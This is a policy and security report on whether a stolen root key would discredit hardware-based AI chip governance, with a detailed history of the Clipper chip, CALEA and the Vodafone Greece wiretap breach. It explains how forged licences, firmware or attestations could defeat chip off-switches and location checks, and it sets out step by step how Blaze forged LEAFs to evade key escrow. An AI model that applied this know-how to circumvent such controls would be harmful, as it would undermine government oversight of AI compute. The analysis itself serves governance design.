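# Whether one root key compromise would discredit hardware-enabled AI chip governance

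## What a root key does in an AI chip and what its loss could discredit

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in an AI chip, its firmware or its enclosure that report on the chip's use or restrict it. AI chips are the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, on which companies train and run large AI models. They are convenient to control because they are physical, expensive and made by very few firms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some of them there. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building part of the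 enforcement into the chips, so that a regulator can verify facts about a chip or the chip can stop working when its permit lapses. Other researchers have since developed this idea. An AI chip governance regime consists of such mechanisms and the laws, agreements and institutions around them.

Most of these designs depend on a root key, the key pair at the top of a chip's chain of trust. An authority holds the private key, and the chip uses a public key fixed in it to check the authority's signatures. A root key is compromised when someone unauthorised obtains the private key or gains the ability to sign with it. Whether one compromise would end political support for the whole approach or only force a repair depends on people and institutions, but also on what the key does.

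### How a chip checks a signature

A digital signature relies on two very large, mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key uses it to turn a message into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made from exactly that message with the private key, but cannot use the public key to make signatures.

The authority may be the chip's maker, as it is today, or a regulator or group of governments, as in some proposals. It keeps the private key off the chip, typically in a tamper-resistant device that signs on request without releasing the key. The public key goes into the silicon at manufacture. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes hardwiring it into the circuit rather than writing it into one-time fuses after manufacture, so that nobody can misconfigure it later. An attacker who takes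 such a chip apart finds only the public key, which doesn't need to be secret.

The most familiar use of the arrangement is to protect firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. At power-on, a small fixed program checks the signature on the next piece of software and loads it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way. Nvidia describes such a boot sequence on the H100, anchored in the chip's hardware.

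An operating licence relies on the same check. In Petrie's design, thousands of small "security blocks" sit across the chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs. At power-on, a block has a usage allowance of zero and does nothing. It generates a nonce, a single-use random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that nonce. If the signature is valid under the block's hardwired public key, the block raises its allowance by a set amount. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block halts at zero. The nonce prevents an owner from replaying an old licence. Petrie estimates that with 128-bit nonces the chance of a match is about one in 10²⁵, even after five years of licensing a million chips. The authority stops a chip by withholding licences rather than by sending an "off" signal, which a smuggler could block by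 shielding the chip.

In attestation, by contrast, the chip signs and a distant party checks the signature. Edgeless Systems, a company that builds software for protected computing, says that every H100 has its own private key, burned into fuses at production, and that Nvidia's certificate authority issues a certificate for the matching public key. At startup, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and signs it. The distant party can verify an unknown chip's key by following the certificates upwards. Nvidia's documentation for its switch trays, which are networking equipment, describes the full chain, from a single identity root through an intermediate authority and the authorities at each factory to the device. To check the chain, the distant party, too, needs a copy of the public root key.

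An attacker who extracts one chip's private key can impersonate only that chip, but one who holds the private root key can vouch for any number of chips, including chips that do not exist.

### What a thief could sign, and why the lock is hard to change

Someone who stole the private root key could sign fake firmware, fake licences or certificates that make false statements appear genuine. A careful chipmaker would use separate keys for these jobs, so the damage would depend on which key was stolen.

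Forged firmware signed with a stolen root key passes the boot check and could then drop a location report, copy the owner's data or stop the chip from working. Attestation offers some protection because the forged firmware's fingerprint will not match the published one, but this fails if the forged code loads early enough to control the attestation report. Forging licences is simpler. Petrie lists theft of the authorisation key as an attack that would permit unlimited valid licences and bypass the off-switch altogether.

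The scale of that failure is unusual because a stolen key requires no extra work on each chip. To defeat the security blocks physically, an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to each chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that even a state with specialised laboratories could not economically do this to thousands of chips. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, identifies whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governance authority. A thief who copies the key therefore gains the same authority, and nothing in the chip ranks the original holder above the thief.

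The usual remedy for a compromised key is revocation, which means declaring the key invalid so that devices refuse whatever it signs. A web browser can receive a revocation through an update, but a chip with one hardwired key has no other key to use instead. New firmware cannot rewrite the circuit, and the firmware would itself need a signature from the compromised key. The authority cannot simply stop signing either, because lawful owners would run out of licences while the thief could keep signing them for customers.

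Designers can prepare for a root key compromise by building in a spare public key and a fuse that retires the first one. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum system in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign. Petrie also worries that an attacker could destroy every copy of the key and so disable every chip. Keeping several backups in different places protects against that, but each backup is another copy to guard. None of these precautions helps a chip that left the factory without them.

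Replacing chips that carry a compromised key would be slow. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden the mechanisms initially, and Ansari cites the same researchers for a further four years before enough chips carried them. Putting a new key into a finished design should take much less engineering, but the second delay would remain because owners do not throw away working chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips made before any such mechanism existed would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. After a compromise, the same would be true of every chip with the old key.

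### The proposals and their maturity in 2026

Location verification is the simplest of the main proposals. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Without the signature, a smuggler could station an ordinary computer near the server to answer in place of the chip. A stolen root key would make this possible again, unless the checker also kept its own record of each chip's original key.

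Ansari reports an estimate that a software version would cost less than a million dollars over several years and use several dozen servers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is more guarded in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", finds significant shortcomings that earlier work had neglected, and recommends physical inspections to follow up leads from timing. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel address the dependence on keys itself. They propose to recognise each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Their method is a proof of concept, but it would still give a checker some evidence after a key had leaked.

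Operating licences go further, since they stop or slow the chip. CNAS proposed a dedicated security module on the chip that would require a periodically renewed licence from the maker or a regulator. Ansari summarises a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 per cent of its performance. Petrie's distributed blocks are a later, more attack-resistant version of the same idea.

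The most ambitious proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, auditable "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could sign claims such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation" without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets and, optionally, blow fuses to destroy the chip. The processor might also block the chip without a firmware update every three months or so. This is a good way to distribute repairs if the key used to sign the updates is secure.

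Ansari's taxonomy is the most systematic attempt to assess which of these mechanisms can be built. It rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development (plausible but without working prototypes), and speculative. The table shows the ratings most relevant here and each mechanism's dependence on a root key.

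| Mechanism | Dependence on a root key | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | None | Currently deployable |
| Location checks in software | Certifies the key that signs the chip's reply | Near-term |
| Attestation on existing commercial chips | Certifies the chip's key; protects its firmware | Near-term |
| Attestation that would withstand a hostile state | The same | Requires research and development |
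| Operating licences and off-switches | Signs every licence | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG claims and rules | Protects firmware and rules; certifies claims | Requires research and development |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Several keys in place of one | Speculative |

These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and Ansari allows that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), an engineering paper from July, supports the broad pattern. Like earlier taxonomies, it treats enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals, not designs that a chip maker could build. Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or Petrie's security blocks, or tested either against physical attack.

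The closest thing to a working scheme is a rule set by Nvidia. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their hardware. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Its records feed audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia presents the tool as a means of verification and does not mention switching chips off. The Chip Security Act, which would write location checks into American law, was still a bill in mid-November, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)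 reported. No regime yet relies on the chips themselves to enforce its rules, so a stolen root key could not defeat that kind of enforcement today.

### Technical failure and political discredit

A mechanism fails technically when it no longer provides the assurance its designers intended. A regime is discredited when the people who sustain it stop supporting the whole approach, not just the broken part. Either can happen without the other. Officials may keep a compromised system because they have nothing better, and a working system may lose support because of a rumoured back door.

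Four outcomes can follow a breach. The regime is abandoned if those responsible end the mechanism and do not replace it with anything of the same kind. Only this outcome counts as discredit in the full sense. The regime is suspended if they stop relying on the mechanism for a time but the law or agreement behind it stands. A suspension that is never lifted is effectively abandonment. The regime is repaired if they replace the faulty key, chip or institution and keep the same requirements. It is tightened if they add requirements, perhaps inspections as well as signatures.

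This support comes from four groups. Legislators pass the mandate and can repeal it. Chip makers have to build the mechanism, and can resist or delay. Buyers can look for another supplier, and other states can refuse the chips or leave an agreement that relies on them. These groups would not all judge the same breach the same way. If a licence-signing key leaked in Petrie's design, the thief could switch chips on but could not switch anyone's off, so legislators and rival states would lose their control while a lawful buyer would lose very little. If a firmware key leaked, the buyer would have to worry that a stranger could spy on the chip or disable it.

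The damage to the regime's credibility should also depend on what its supporters promised beforehand. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find. Ansari also warns against laws that presume mechanisms that do not yet exist, because unenforceable mandates erode a regulator's credibility. After a key theft, a government that had promoted the chips as unbreakable would have more to explain than one that had planned for theft and kept an independent way to verify compliance if the chips' own keys failed.

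### What older breaches can and cannot tell

There is no broken chip governance regime to study, so the main evidence has to come from public breaches of other systems that depended on a secret, a trusted device or a trusted inspector. Unlike surveys or expert forecasts, which could only capture what people expect to do, these cases show what legislators, firms and foreign governments did after a breach.

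The evidence comes from a handful of cases, which can show that an outcome is possible and suggest its cause, but not establish its probability. It omits breaches that stayed secret or that nobody found interesting enough to write up. The systems also differ from AI chips. Telephone networks, web certificates and identity cards give their users something they want, whereas a control on an AI chip mostly serves someone other than the chip's owner. The Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for investigators, is closer in that respect. Arms control involves comparable parties, but Ansari notes that border guards can detect radiation from nuclear material, that the International Atomic Energy Agency works by consent and cannot disable a reactor remotely, and that its regime took decades to build.

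Five questions make such unlike cases comparable.

1. What exactly failed? A stolen key, a design flaw and an abuse by the operator call for different remedies, and only the first is a root key compromise in the strict sense.
2. Who revealed it? An operator that announces a breach with a fix in hand starts from a better position than one that a critic or an enemy has exposed.
3. How entrenched was the system? Entrenchment is the extent to which law already required it, and people had installed it and come to depend on it, when the breach occurred.
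4. Did a repair or a substitute exist? The wait for new chips makes this the hardest of the five for a regime built on fused keys.
5. Who gained from ending it? Opponents who wanted the system gone before the breach may use the failure as an argument without having changed their minds about anything.

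## The Clipper chip: an exposed flaw and the end of key escrow

In April 1993 the United States government announced the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant chip that encrypted telephone calls but let investigators decrypt them. The chip was central to a policy of key escrow, under which a government or third party holds keys that can decrypt users' communications. In 1994 a researcher showed that users could block investigators' access. By the end of the decade the government had abandoned key escrow.

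The government pursued key escrow for about three more years after the Clipper chip's flaw became public, and much of the opposition that gradually weakened the policy was already in place by then. This counts against the view, common in retellings, that the flaw ended key escrow. If that view were right, it would be a bad sign for AI chips, because one technical embarrassment would have been enough to end a hardware control backed by the White House and the intelligence agencies.

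### How investigators would have decrypted a call

The chip grew out of a telephone accessory. In 1992 AT&T announced a box that plugged in between a telephone and its handset to encrypt calls with DES, the federal encryption standard of the time. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the box to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, hurriedly planned a replacement for DES that would let investigators decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use it and recalled the original model, and in return the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new one, the TSD-3600E, which sold for more than $1,000.

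Buyers of the new model got stronger encryption along with the escrow. Its cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, against 56 bits for DES. Every added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so the extra 24 bits multiplied the work by almost 17 million. The NSA kept Skipjack secret and allowed it only inside tamper-resistant chips, because anyone who knew the cipher could have built a device that used it without the escrow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that sets federal computer standards, gave this reason in its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994).

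All the keys in the escrow system were symmetric, meaning the same secret number both encrypts and decrypts. The two chips in a call agreed on an 80-bit session key, which they used for that call only. Each chip also had its own permanent 80-bit unit key. The government kept a copy of every unit key in two parts, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury Department. All compatible chips shared a family key, which the government also put into a special decoder for investigators.

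At the start of a call, each chip created a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) and sent it over the line. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes the LEAF's structure.

1. The chip encrypted the 80-bit session key with its unit key, which produced another 80 bits.
2. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The checksum was a number calculated from the session key and other data, and the receiving chip used it to detect a wrong or altered LEAF.
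3. It encrypted all 128 bits with the family key.

An investigator with a court order worked through these layers in reverse. The decoder used the family key to remove the outer layer and reveal the serial number. The investigator sent that number to the two escrow agencies, and each returned its part of the unit key. Each part was 80 bits long. The key had a 0 wherever the two parts matched and a 1 wherever they differed, so one part alone revealed nothing about it. The complete unit key decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call. Froomkin (1996) points out in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that an investigator who had obtained a unit key could decrypt all later calls on that telephone, whoever was at the other end.

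All this depended on users sending a genuine LEAF, so the designers built the chip to decrypt nothing until it received a LEAF that passed its check. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the 16-bit checksum and could not verify that the 80 encrypted bits contained the session key or that the serial number was real.

Nobody was required to buy the chip, because Congress had given the executive no power to control private encryption. As Froomkin explains, the administration tried to use its purchasing power to spread the chip. If federal agencies bought escrowed telephones in bulk, the price would fall, and anyone who wanted to talk securely to the government would need a compatible phone. In February 1994 the Commerce Department approved the design as a federal standard, voluntary even for federal agencies. NIST estimated that the escrow system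 would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

### How Blaze got round the control

The NSA supplied the equipment Blaze used to expose the flaw. After he and a colleague published a fair summary of an NSA briefing, the agency invited him to its headquarters and lent him prototypes of its next escrow device. The device was a plug-in computer card for encrypting e-mail and files, code-named Tessera and later Fortezza. Its Capstone chip included all the functions of the Clipper chip, and a programmer could send data directly to it. The agency asked only that Blaze look for interesting uses, and agreed that he could publish the results.

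Blaze investigated how the card stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a usable LEAF. The simplest tricks failed. The card rejected a LEAF if he changed any one of its 128 bits, and it rejected a LEAF saved from an earlier session key. The checksum evidently covered both the session key and the rest of the LEAF, but it was weak because it was short.

The checksum is 16 bits long, so it has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. If someone gives the card 128 random bits instead of a real LEAF, the card decrypts them with the family key and gets what is effectively another random string. The 16 bits in the checksum's position have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. A user who keeps trying random strings needs 65,536 attempts on average, and has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within that many.

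The two parties agree on a session key in the normal way. The sender's software then tests random strings on the sender's own card until the card accepts one, and sends that string in place of the real LEAF. The receiving chip makes the same check, accepts the string and starts decrypting. The recipient does not have to cooperate or know. An investigator who later opens the false LEAF with the family key finds a valid checksum, but the serial number and the encrypted session key are random bits.

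Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment, so 65,536 attempts would take about 42 minutes. An earlier draft of the paper gave 28 minutes, the figure NIST quoted in its public reply. Either is far too long to wait for a telephone call to connect, but the delay matters much less for e-mail or stored files. With 60 cards in parallel, the search would take under 45 seconds. Blaze built an encrypted file-storage program that did the search in the background, and found that it otherwise worked exactly like the approved version. He did not run the attack on the telephone.

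Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow could do so more easily, without a search. The sender left out the LEAF, and the receiver's card generated its own and fed it back to itself. Blaze thought this method less dangerous to the programme in most markets because it worked only between modified devices, while the random search let one person evade escrow and still communicate with everyone else.

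The designers had known about the weakness. In a technical reply, NIST (1994) explained that industry at first opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the LEAF could then make the device difficult to use. Companies later accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the serial number took 32, up from an original 25 so that several manufacturers could have their own ranges. That left 16 bits for the checksum, which the designers judged enough for telephones, where the delay would deter most people.

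The flaw could also be fixed, at least in new devices. Blaze suggested including only 64 of the 80 encrypted session-key bits in the LEAF and letting investigators find the other 16 by trial, which would add a few seconds to their work. The checksum could then grow to 32 bits. At 38 milliseconds per attempt, the average search on one card would have taken about five years instead of 42 minutes. An even longer checksum would have required a larger LEAF and changes to much of the surrounding equipment. NIST said the NSA had already added other safeguards to the production version of the card.

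### Evading a control and stealing its key

Blaze carried out the attack through the card's normal interface. He never learned the family key or any unit key, and he had no access to the escrow agencies' records. The attack did not let him read other people's calls, forge their messages or disable their telephones. He observed that the method in one sense made its users safer, because it removed the LEAF as a point of attack.

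Unlike the flaw Blaze found, which let users evade a control, a stolen root key lets an outsider use it. The Clipper equivalent would have been the theft of the family key and both parts of the unit keys, which would have let the thief listen to any Clipper call. During the public consultation on the standard, one industry organisation warned that disclosing even a single unit key would expose everything that device had ever encrypted. NIST replied that procedures for guarding the keys were outside the scope of the standard, and that later designs could add technical protection.

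Clipper was more exposed to key theft than an AI chip with a well-designed root key would be. Every Clipper chip contained the secret family key, while an AI chip needs to hold only the public half of the root key. A study for the government estimated that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to get through the Clipper chip's casing. A laboratory that succeeded would have obtained a secret shared across the whole system.

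How much we can learn about AI chips from Clipper therefore depends on which key a thief steals. The theft of a licence-signing key would hurt the regulator and hardly affect lawful owners, much like the flaw Blaze demonstrated. The harm would be on a larger scale, because one thief could sign licences for everyone, whereas each Clipper user had to search for a new false LEAF for each session.

Clipper is a poor guide to the theft of a firmware key, which would endanger lawful buyers as well. Blaze's discovery didn't threaten Clipper users, so it doesn't show how customers behave when a breach puts them at risk. It was also milder than most root key compromises would be. If it had clearly ended key escrow on its own, that would be strong evidence that a hardware control is politically fragile. Key escrow surviving it would be much weaker evidence of resilience, because a policy that survives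 a mild failure may still collapse after a severe one.

The government also had an excuse that the operators of an AI chip regime might lack. NIST said in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that its researchers had always accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. It would have been easier for such a person to buy a different device or encrypt the call a second time. Clipper was meant to catch the careless majority. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, said at the time that the government was counting on most criminals not to take the trouble. An off-switch meant to stop a hostile state or a professional smuggler has to work against people who will take the trouble, so its sponsors could hardly dismiss a method of evasion by saying that few people would bother with it.

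### What the government did next

Blaze sent his draft to colleagues and to his contacts at the NSA, who took it in good humour. Someone passed it to the *New York Times*, which put the story at the top of its front page on 2 June 1994. Markoff (1994), in *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*, called the finding perhaps the most compelling criticism yet, because the technology did not work as advertised. Another programmer, Ken Shirriff, had already pointed out in an internet newsgroup that January that the checksum might be open to a random search, but the *Times* was reporting a working demonstration from inside the company that sold the telephone.

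The NSA accepted that the flaw existed but said that Clipper remained useful. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who supported Clipper and had helped the government evaluate it, told Markoff that the discovery did not undermine the technology. NIST argued in a statement issued the same day that the chip still gave users very secure communications and still helped the police.

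The telephone still failed commercially. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip. The government was the telephone's only major customer, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, an online history of the device. Most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. By January 1995 an analyst in the *Wall Street Journal* had called the Clipper chip dead.

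The computer card did better than the telephone. Froomkin reported in 1996 that the Defense Department had adopted the card, Fortezza, for its new messaging system, with a projected two million users. Blaze had carried out his attack on a prototype of the card, where a 42-minute wait could be tolerable, and he doubted that the attack was practical on the telephone. The telephone still failed while the card found a large customer, which suggests that the flaw did not decide the outcome. The production card had extra safeguards, and the Defense Department could order its own staff to use it. The telephone depended on voluntary buyers, and very few people wanted it.

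The administration kept the idea behind the chip but moved to what it called software key escrow, in which approved private firms would hold the keys and companies could use ciphers other than Skipjack. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally could not get a licence to sell products abroad with keys longer than 40 bits. As an incentive to adopt escrow, the new plan let them export products with keys of up to 64 bits if the products met a list of conditions. The conditions Froomkin describes include that the software had to stop working if anyone altered it, prevent users from encrypting a message more than once, and refuse to communicate with products that lacked escrow.

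Those conditions, whether or not Blaze prompted them, show that officials still worried about evasion. But the main changes addressed other complaints. Private keyholders were meant to satisfy people who did not trust the government with the keys, and looser export rules were meant to satisfy companies that wanted foreign sales. Among the possible outcomes of a breach, this counts as repair, because the government gave up one chip and one set of keyholders but kept the requirement that someone hold a key for the police.

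In July 1996 the administration announced another version of key escrow, now called key recovery. It presented the stored keys partly as a service to customers, who might lose their own. That October it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building key recovery into future products. Licences would last six months at a time, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and the encryption firm RSA, formed a Key Recovery Alliance, which grew to more than fifty members. More than two years after the front-page story, the government had attracted far more corporate partners for key recovery than for Clipper, which had only one manufacturer.

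In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the policy based on interviews, Jarvis and Martin say it is unknown whether the companies ever intended to deliver. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, praised the alliance when it started, but less than a year later he wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He told the interviewers that some members had joined only because they did not want to refuse the government outright.

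Meanwhile, outside bodies turned against the policy. In 1996 the National Research Council, in a study requested by Congress, recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States and that the government progressively relax export controls. The administration also needed other countries to adopt compatible systems, since foreign buyers had little reason to accept a product that only the US government could unlock. It asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to endorse key escrow. France was in favour, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds, and the OECD's 1997 guidelines did not support it. That October the European Commission explicitly rejected key escrow, arguing that people who feared monitoring might avoid electronic commerce.

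*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) traces how the export rules were then loosened. In late 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to a less restrictive one. It later dropped the requirement that exporters keep keys. In September 1999 the White House removed virtually all restrictions on exports of retail encryption products of any key length. The need for export permission had been the government's main means of persuading companies to accept escrow, so its removal marks the end of the policy more clearly than any announcement about the chip. The government kept its other powers over communications, including those under a 1994 law that required telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps.

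### Whether the flaw ended the policy

Kehl and colleagues at the think tank New America call Blaze's paper the final death blow for the chip. They reason, plausibly, that if the government could lock itself out of its own surveillance system, it had little claim to tell companies how to design theirs. The timing also fits, since the press was writing off the chip within about seven months. Jarvis and Martin cite two other works, by Brantly and by Riebe and colleagues, that hold the research wholly or partly responsible for the end of key escrow.

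But the chip was in serious trouble before May 1994. When NIST consulted the public in 1993, it received 320 comments. Kehl and colleagues count only two in favour, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the chip, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments. A March 1994 poll is better evidence of public opinion, and it found that 80 per cent of Americans were opposed. Many of the country's largest computer companies had objected within weeks of the original announcement. By June 1993 a software trade association had pointed out that foreign companies already offered 143 encryption products, compared with 133 from American companies. The article that revealed the flaw also mentioned an existing fear that foreign customers would shun equipment to which the US government held the keys.

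Without sales figures from before and after June 1994, it is impossible to say how many buyers the flaw put off. Most of the organised opposition began before the flaw was disclosed, so the flaw did not cause it. The flaw did give these opponents a new argument that was easy to explain.

Jarvis and Martin made the most direct attempt to find out why the government gave up. They requested 55 interviews, and just over a fifth of the people they approached agreed. In early 2021 they interviewed eleven people, including two former NSA officials, a former under secretary of commerce, the co-chair of President Clinton's committee on encryption, Denning, Bidzos, a software industry lobbyist and several privacy campaigners. They asked everyone the same questions about the influence of industry, independent cryptographers and civil rights litigation.

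The paper concludes that the decisive cause was industry's argument that key escrow would make American companies lose their foreign markets. Bruce McConnell, the committee's co-chair, called industry the strongest voice and the biggest factor. Denning thought it had perhaps played the largest part. She added that the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption at the time, which weakened the case for escrow from the start. William Reinsch, the former under secretary, did not think there was one cause, but said everyone understood the policy could not work if companies did not want it to. He and McConnell also described a security reason for giving way. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, the government would know more about American products than about Israeli or Russian ones.

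Other interviewees weighed the causes differently. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, believed that industry and privacy groups had won together, and that the privacy groups might not have won alone. He also said that nobody had looked closely at whether foreign customers would refuse escrowed products. The argument that they would refuse may therefore have succeeded without being true. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, was the only interviewee to dismiss industry's influence. He credited public concern for privacy and court rulings against the export controls. Jarvis and Martin question whether he was well placed to see the lobbying, and McConnell recalled that the court cases never came up in the policy papers sent to senior officials.

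None of the eleven interviewees named Blaze's discovery as the decisive cause, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The question about cryptographers mentioned Philip Zimmermann, who wrote a free encryption program, but none of the questions mentioned Blaze or the flaw. The interviewees were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, some of them under secrecy rules, and the authors acknowledge that they may have wanted to protect their reputations. The eleven volunteers were also a small and possibly unrepresentative group. Bidzos, for example, had led the lobbying campaign whose success he was asked to judge.

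The paper's strongest argument against Blaze's influence is that the flaw became public in 1994 and the policy was still active in 1997. A weaker one is that the NSA took the research well and afterwards trusted Blaze with a prototype card, but by Blaze's account he already had the card and used it to find the flaw. The paper also says that technical criticism in general had at most a minor effect. One of its interviewees, the privacy advocate Jim Dempsey, gave it more credit. He said that a 1997 report on the risks of key recovery, by leading cryptographers including Blaze, had made it impossible for the government to claim that it knew what it was doing. If he is right, technical experts did help end the policy, but through a broad argument that any such system would be costly and insecure. Fixing Blaze's flaw with a longer checksum would not have answered that argument.

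Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the chip with the policy. Kehl and colleagues use the phrase "death blow" for the Clipper chip, and their account follows key escrow for several more years. Jarvis and Martin explain why the whole policy ended. The flaw may well have hastened the end of a telephone that hardly anyone wanted to buy, but it is much harder to connect to the decisions of 1997 to 1999, when that product was no longer under discussion.

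Blaze takes roughly this view. He wrote in 2011 that his paper might have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sound mechanism. A growing store of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target for thieves. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt communications at almost no extra cost. Blaze opposed the policy, so he had reason to think it unworkable in any form, but he did not claim credit for its defeat even though he had reason to.

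The case suggests that a technical failure does most harm to a control that people are still free to refuse. No law required Clipper, few people had installed it and nobody depended on it, so companies and customers could abandon it without losing anything. An AI chip regime would be in a similar position if a key leaked while governments were still trying to persuade chip makers to join. Foreign customers could go elsewhere for encryption because a competent programmer anywhere could write the software. This gave the companies that opposed key escrow an advantage that today's chip makers, including Nvidia, which cited Clipper in 2025 as a warning against off-switches, have only in part. Very few firms can make the most advanced AI chips, so a buyer who distrusts an American control has to find another supplier whose chips are good enough.

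## Telephone wiretap systems that stayed mandatory after intruders used them

Key escrow never became entrenched, because nobody had to buy a Clipper telephone. But in October 1994, less than five months after the chip's flaw made the front page, Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA, which requires telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks.

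Intruders have since misused a wiretap system in Greece and apparently reached several in the United States, and both countries kept the systems. Blaze's trick against Clipper endangered nobody who owned the chip, but these intruders spied on the phone companies' own customers, as a thief with an AI chip's firmware key might. The breaches therefore test whether a mandate can survive harm to users, which Clipper could not. Neither case is known to have involved a stolen root key, so the comparison covers the harm to users but not how the intruders caused it.

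### What the 1994 law requires

Police once tapped a suspect's line by attaching clips to it at the local exchange. Digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones defeated that method, as Landau (2024) explains in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*. The FBI proposed a law in 1992, but telephone companies and civil liberties groups blocked it. In 1994 the FBI succeeded with a bill that offered $500 million towards converting old equipment.

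Under CALEA, a carrier that receives a court order must be able to isolate one customer's communications and pass them to the government. It must also supply details such as the numbers dialled, if they are reasonably available, and deliver everything to a place outside its premises. It must do this unobtrusively and without exposing anyone else's calls. Police cannot dictate the design of the equipment, but manufacturers must provide the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

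Two other provisions became important after the American breach. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that any interception inside their switching premises begins only with lawful authority and the active involvement of a carrier employee. The Act also does not cover messaging services or require carriers to decrypt what customers have encrypted themselves.

Like a mandate for AI chips, CALEA requires commercial equipment to include a function that serves someone other than the customer, and the customer cannot decline it. The law spread slowly. Its main duties took effect only in 1998, and equipment installed before 1995 counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it, unless the government paid to convert it. In 2005 the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services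 that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and a divided appeals court upheld the extension.

### Vodafone Greece

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders secretly took control of the wiretapping function in switches used by Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. They tapped about 100 telephones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the American embassy. The Swedish company Ericsson made the switches, and a 2003 upgrade had added its wiretapping function to them, although Vodafone had not bought the management software through which staff normally enter police requests. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs these events from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

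In January 2005 a switch reported undelivered text messages, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. About five weeks later, Ericsson found the unauthorised software by accident. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its immediate removal, which probably warned the intruders, and then told the government, which made the affair public in February 2006.

That December a Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. Nobody had identified the intruders. The Register (2007) reported that police had made no arrests and that speculation centred on foreign intelligence agencies.

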